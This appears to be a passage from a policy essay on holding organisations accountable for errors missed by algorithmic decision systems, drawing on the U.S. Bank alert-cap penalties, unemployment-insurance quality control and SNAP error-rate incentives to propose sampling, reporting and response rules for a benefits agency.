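The agency can keep every record, draw a sound sample and judge it carefully, and still repeat the same mistakes if nobody has to act on the results. Someone has to be responsible for what happens after reviewers find a miss, and someone else needs the power to hold that person to account.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or a whole organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which could be a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices can only criticise an agency, but parliament can then put pressure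 on the minister in charge. Bovens includes consequences because an actor who could never face any would only be supplying information.

A log supplies only information. Even if the agency published its entire decision log every night, nobody would have to explain an entry or even read one. To meet Bovens's definition of accountability, the agency could make its director of payments answer to the external auditor and give a minister the power to replace the director.

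### How U.S. Bank stopped testing

American banks must watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. U.S. Bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace to score accounts and raise alerts for its investigators. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts based on the size of its staff, so an account with a high score might raise no alert because other accounts scored higher.

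The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), filed to enforce FinCEN's penalty, reports that under one cap, part of the bank's software raised 1,500 alerts a month for review in 2004 but only 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also capped the six busiest of its 22 search rules. For much of this time it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and an employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

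From 2007, staff tested the caps on the search rules by investigating a sample of cases just below them. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed had led to a suspicious activity report. According to the complaint, the averages were between 30% and 80%. A sample from just below a cap can't show how many suspicious transactions the bank missed in total, but 50% was a very strong reason to raise the caps. In the invented agency, reviewers would find an error in only one of every 17 cases near the threshold.

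Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended them because they showed it was failing to deal with an ongoing problem.

The warnings had started by December 2009, when the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could argue the test results called for more investigations. In 2013 employees prepared slides for the chief executive that described the caps and warned of possible fines. The chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added favourable information about the programme.

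The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had recommended an independent review of the software. The employee who managed the software wrote the review himself and asked a colleague to sign it. He told the colleague that a regulator might one day force the bank to hire outside auditors, but "[u]ntil we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient".

Questions from the OCC led the bank to hire outside lawyers in June 2014. A consultant then examined 68 accounts that the search rules had picked out in 2013 but had fallen below the caps. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity in 26 of them (38%).

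### The look-back and the penalties

The bank searched 1.7 billion transactions in ordinary accounts, along with several hundred thousand others, and generated more than 24,000 new alerts. These led to 2,121 late reports.

| What the bank had failed to examine | Late reports | Value of the transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts suppressed by caps and other limits | 1,528 | Over $318 million |
| High-risk customers and cash services | 162 | Over $380 million |
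| Transfers through a large money transmitter | 431 | Over $12 million |
| Total | 2,121 | Over $700 million |

Each search covered only six months, but the bank had kept its caps for at least five years, so the true number of missed reports must be higher.

FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million. The bank could satisfy it by paying $70 million to the Treasury, provided its parent company also paid what it owed under a separate agreement with prosecutors. Under that agreement, the parent forfeited $528 million. The OCC imposed its own penalty of $75 million. Assuming an investigator cost $100,000 a year, the bank could have doubled a team of 30 for five years for $15 million.

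FinCEN later imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate. ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reports an objection that such a penalty might be illegal, because only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are responsible for gaps in a bank's programme. If the objection is right, an executive could refuse to pay for more investigators and leave a subordinate responsible for the missed reports. The benefits agency can avoid this by making whoever controls the budget for caseworkers responsible for the miss rate.

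The government also asked the court to order the bank to meet with FinCEN once a year for two years. The bank would have to explain why its staffing was sufficient and describe the independent tests of its software. These meetings would fit Bovens's definition closely, because the bank would have to justify itself to a body that had already shown it could impose penalties.

### Who runs the sample

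*Quality Control in the Federal-State Unemployment Insurance System* (eCFR, 1987), the regulation behind the random checks of US unemployment payments, requires each state to have a review unit that is independent of the staff whose work it checks and does not answer to them. The Department of Labor reviews the states' samples and methods. States can't opt out of the programme, and a state that fails to maintain it can lose its federal grants for running unemployment insurance.

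The benefits agency could adopt similar rules before it draws its first sample.

| Decision | Rule for the agency | What happened at U.S. Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the sample | The external auditor | The bank's own staff chose and reviewed the cases |
| Who can stop or shrink it | Only the board, after publishing its reasons and the auditor's opinion | The bank ended the tests when they showed a problem |
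| Who receives the results | The chief executive, board and auditor on the same day, in the reviewers' own words | The chief compliance officer edited the slides |
| Who must act | The director who controls the caseworker budget | The officer who warned about staffing had to ask a superior for more people |

The external auditor needs a contract that the director of payments can't cancel. Otherwise the director could end the sampling by replacing the auditor.

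### Fixing the response before the result is known

The benefits agency should decide which results will require which action before it sees them, unlike U.S. Bank, whose managers could decide what to do after they had seen the 50% figure.

Suppose it wants to keep the miss rate below 1%. It could promise to act whenever the rate in its sample exceeds 1%, but samples vary. If the true rate were 0.9%, a sample of 1,500 would exceed 1% more than a quarter of the time. Using the 95% interval instead gives these rules:

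| Misses among 1,500 decisions | What the agency can conclude | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The miss rate is very probably below 1% | Continue the yearly sample |
| 8 to 23 | The rate could be above or below 1% | Review another 1,500 decisions within three months |
| 24 or more | The rate is very probably above 1% | Change the rule, model or threshold within 60 days, then draw a new sample |

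With 15 misses, the agency would have to pay about $56,250 for another 1,500 reviews. It should set the limits for the combined sample of 3,000 in advance. If the true miss rate were 2%, the first sample would contain 24 or more misses about nine times in ten.

Each fault needs its own response, whatever the overall miss rate. If the shared-account check failed in a single sampled decision, that should start a look-back, even if the sample contains only seven misses.

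The rules also need funding. Lowering the threshold to cover the 80,000 cases just below it would cost about $3 million a year if each took as long as an audit review. Without a reserve for this, managers would be tempted to do what U.S. Bank did and limit the number of flags to what their existing staff could review.

A badly designed trigger can reward the wrong behaviour. From fiscal 2028, a law will require US states that make too many payment errors to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state with an error rate of at least 6% but less than 8% must pay 5% of the benefits. A state that distributes $1 billion in benefits would owe nothing at 5.9% and $50 million at 6%. The national error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026).

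States with the highest SNAP error rates get more time before their payments start. APHSA, which represents state human-services agencies, counts seven such states, all with rates above 13.33%. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that a rate of at least 13.34% in 2026 could delay a state's payments until fiscal 2030. A state at 13% could therefore save money by making slightly more errors. The benefits agency should require a steadily stronger response as the miss rate rises, so that a worse result never brings relief.

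### Telling people and putting errors right

The unemployment regulation does not require states to change their laws on when a decision becomes final, which helps explain why Georgia could not pay some claims it had wrongly refused. Before it starts sampling, the benefits agency should obtain the legal power to reopen any decision that an audit finds wrong.

Underpaid claimants should then receive their arrears without having to apply. A letter should explain what the agency got wrong, how it calculated the amount and how to challenge it. The agency should decide in advance whether to recover overpayments that claimants did not cause, such as the £100 in the example record. Demanding repayment might be lawful, but it would give claimants a reason to fear a random review.

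States must publish their unemployment results in a standard format at the same time each year. A fixed date prevents managers from holding back a bad result until they have a better one. The benefits agency should report how many decisions it sampled, how many misses it found, the 95% interval and the number of unresolved cases. For each fault, it should also state how many people the look-back identified and whether it met its repair deadline. It can keep the exact threshold confidential if publishing it would help people commit fraud.

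### Dividing the work between supplier and user

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the supplier of SearchSpace recommended that U.S. Bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts. The bank kept this setting until 2013, by which time FinCEN guidance had shown that such caps fell below industry standards. FinCEN had good reason to hold the bank responsible, because the bank had the test results and could change the setting. But a supplier's recommendation can affect all of its customers, so suppliers should have duties too.

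A contract could require the supplier to:

- list every setting that can suppress a flag;
- record each case in which a setting suppressed one;
- keep old versions of the model available for as long as the user keeps its decision records;
- inform all its customers when one of them finds a fault in the software.

The organization using the system should set the threshold based on its own miss rate, because the right level depends on its claimants and staff. It should also draw the sample, report faults to the supplier and compensate the people affected.

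The list of settings matters because some are hard to discover from test results. U.S. Bank had a rule that stopped its searches from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A review of only three searches found that the rule had suppressed about 6,900 useful alerts. Tests of cases just below the caps would probably have missed this, because many of the suppressed cases may have scored well above the caps. A random sample of all unflagged cases could have included suppressed cases.

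### When staff alter the records

People who have to answer for the records also have a reason to make them look better. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, 87 of whom worked for organisations that automatically recorded information about their systems. Most of those who had seen their organisation change as a result considered the changes positive, and some reported that employees had become more careful.

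But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people "performing mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also mention that employees might falsify records outright, but they did not measure how often this happens.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and relied on the participants' accounts of their own experience. Most had worked in their roles for five years or less. The survey can show that a practice exists and suggest what to look for, but it can't establish that 23% of organisations have the problem, because the participants were not a random sample. Altered records may not be rare, even though only one participant described them. That account came from an optional written answer, and other participants may not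 have known about such changes or wanted to mention them.

An auditor who compared copies from before and after the audit would miss the changes that participant described, because the copies would be identical. But if the agency adds each change as a new record and regularly sends checkpoints to its auditor, both the alteration and its reversal will remain visible.

The agency can also reduce the motive for tampering by using the audit to find faults in the system and judging individual performance from other evidence. In the survey, 47% of participants said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If a caseworker's pay depends on how few errors appear in the log, some caseworkers will probably tamper with the log instead of improving their work.

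### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight move the blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better work, but they had not chosen the software. Likewise, a caseworker in the benefits agency can correct a flagged claim but can't change the threshold that left another claim unflagged.

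Green would place the main responsibility on institutions, in two stages. First, before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing whether the use is acceptable at all, how much the decision depends on individual judgement and whether the algorithm is reliable. If people are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

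For the benefits agency, this would probably mean automating the payment formula but leaving caseworkers to decide whether two people live as a couple.

Green accepts that better training and design are likely to make individual reviewers somewhat more reliable, for example by having people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But checking a prediction can be harder than making one, and training has reduced people's excessive trust in automation without eliminating it. Even perfect reviewers would not make an agency's leaders answer for choosing a system that should never have been used.

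A more serious difficulty is that institutions also fail. U.S. Bank had a compliance department and a regulator that examined its software in 2008 and 2010, yet the caps stayed in place for years. At DUO, nobody followed up early warnings about how staff selected students. Approval before launch also can't reveal misses that appear only when claimants or the rules change. Green asks agencies to monitor algorithms after adopting them, mainly by studying how people use them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged decisions would add evidence on misses, which such monitoring lacks.

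Approval also takes time. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers, delaying its use leaves claimants with more errors. Green limits the proposal to high-stakes uses, but those are also where delay can do the most harm. A city council could reduce this harm by first approving a small trial with a fixed end date and random sampling from the first day.

### The fear of creating evidence

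Managers may avoid measuring misses because the results could be used against them. When U.S. Bank's new anti-money-laundering officer emailed concerns about unmonitored transfers in December 2012, the chief compliance officer dismissed them and reprimanded the officer for putting them in writing. The fear was reasonable, since FinCEN later used the bank's own test results and internal messages as evidence.

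Ending the tests didn't protect the bank. Under the law FinCEN applied, a "willful" violation includes recklessness and deliberate blindness, so the government did not have to prove that anyone knew about particular suspicious transactions. It used the decision to stop testing as part of its case against the bank. But where a law punishes only errors that managers know about, managers are safer if they never draw a sample.

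Rewarding low error rates creates a different problem, because it gives states a reason to hide errors. The Department of Agriculture used to pay bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved error rates in food aid, and could penalise states with high rates that did not improve. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that between 2008 and 2013 several states followed a consultant's advice and biased their reviews to lower their rates. According to the Agriculture Department's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2021), Wisconsin gave cases with errors extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the finding or dropping the case, and left verifying information out of documents made available to the federal government. Wisconsin was not entitled to the bonuses it received for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that a later settlement with Louisiana was the fifth with a state agency.

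The new food-aid law puts far more money at stake than the bonuses did. It may lead to real improvements. OPB describes a survey in which most state agencies were already analysing the causes of their errors, and many planned to hire more staff to reduce them. Federal reviewers will have to distinguish real improvements from apparent ones produced by biased reviews.

Under the unemployment regulation, by contrast, the Department of Labor can withhold grants from a state that doesn't run the sampling programme, but it cannot use penalties or funding incentives to make states reach a particular error rate. States therefore have less reason to hide errors. They may also have less reason to prevent them, and the national error rate has usually exceeded the separate legal limit of 10%.

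A regulator could combine the better parts of both systems by penalising organisations that don't measure their misses, or that measure them but don't act by the agreed deadline. It could reduce or waive fines for faults that an organisation finds in its own random sample and reports promptly. To keep reporting honest, the regulator should recheck a random selection of the reviewers' findings, including decisions they judged correct, because Wisconsin's method would not recheck those.

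The regulator could instead let organisations keep their findings confidential, as US credit law does for some voluntary tests. That might encourage more organisations to look for misses, but the people affected might never learn they were owed money. Reducing the fine is fairer to those people, as long as the organisation still must pay the arrears in full.
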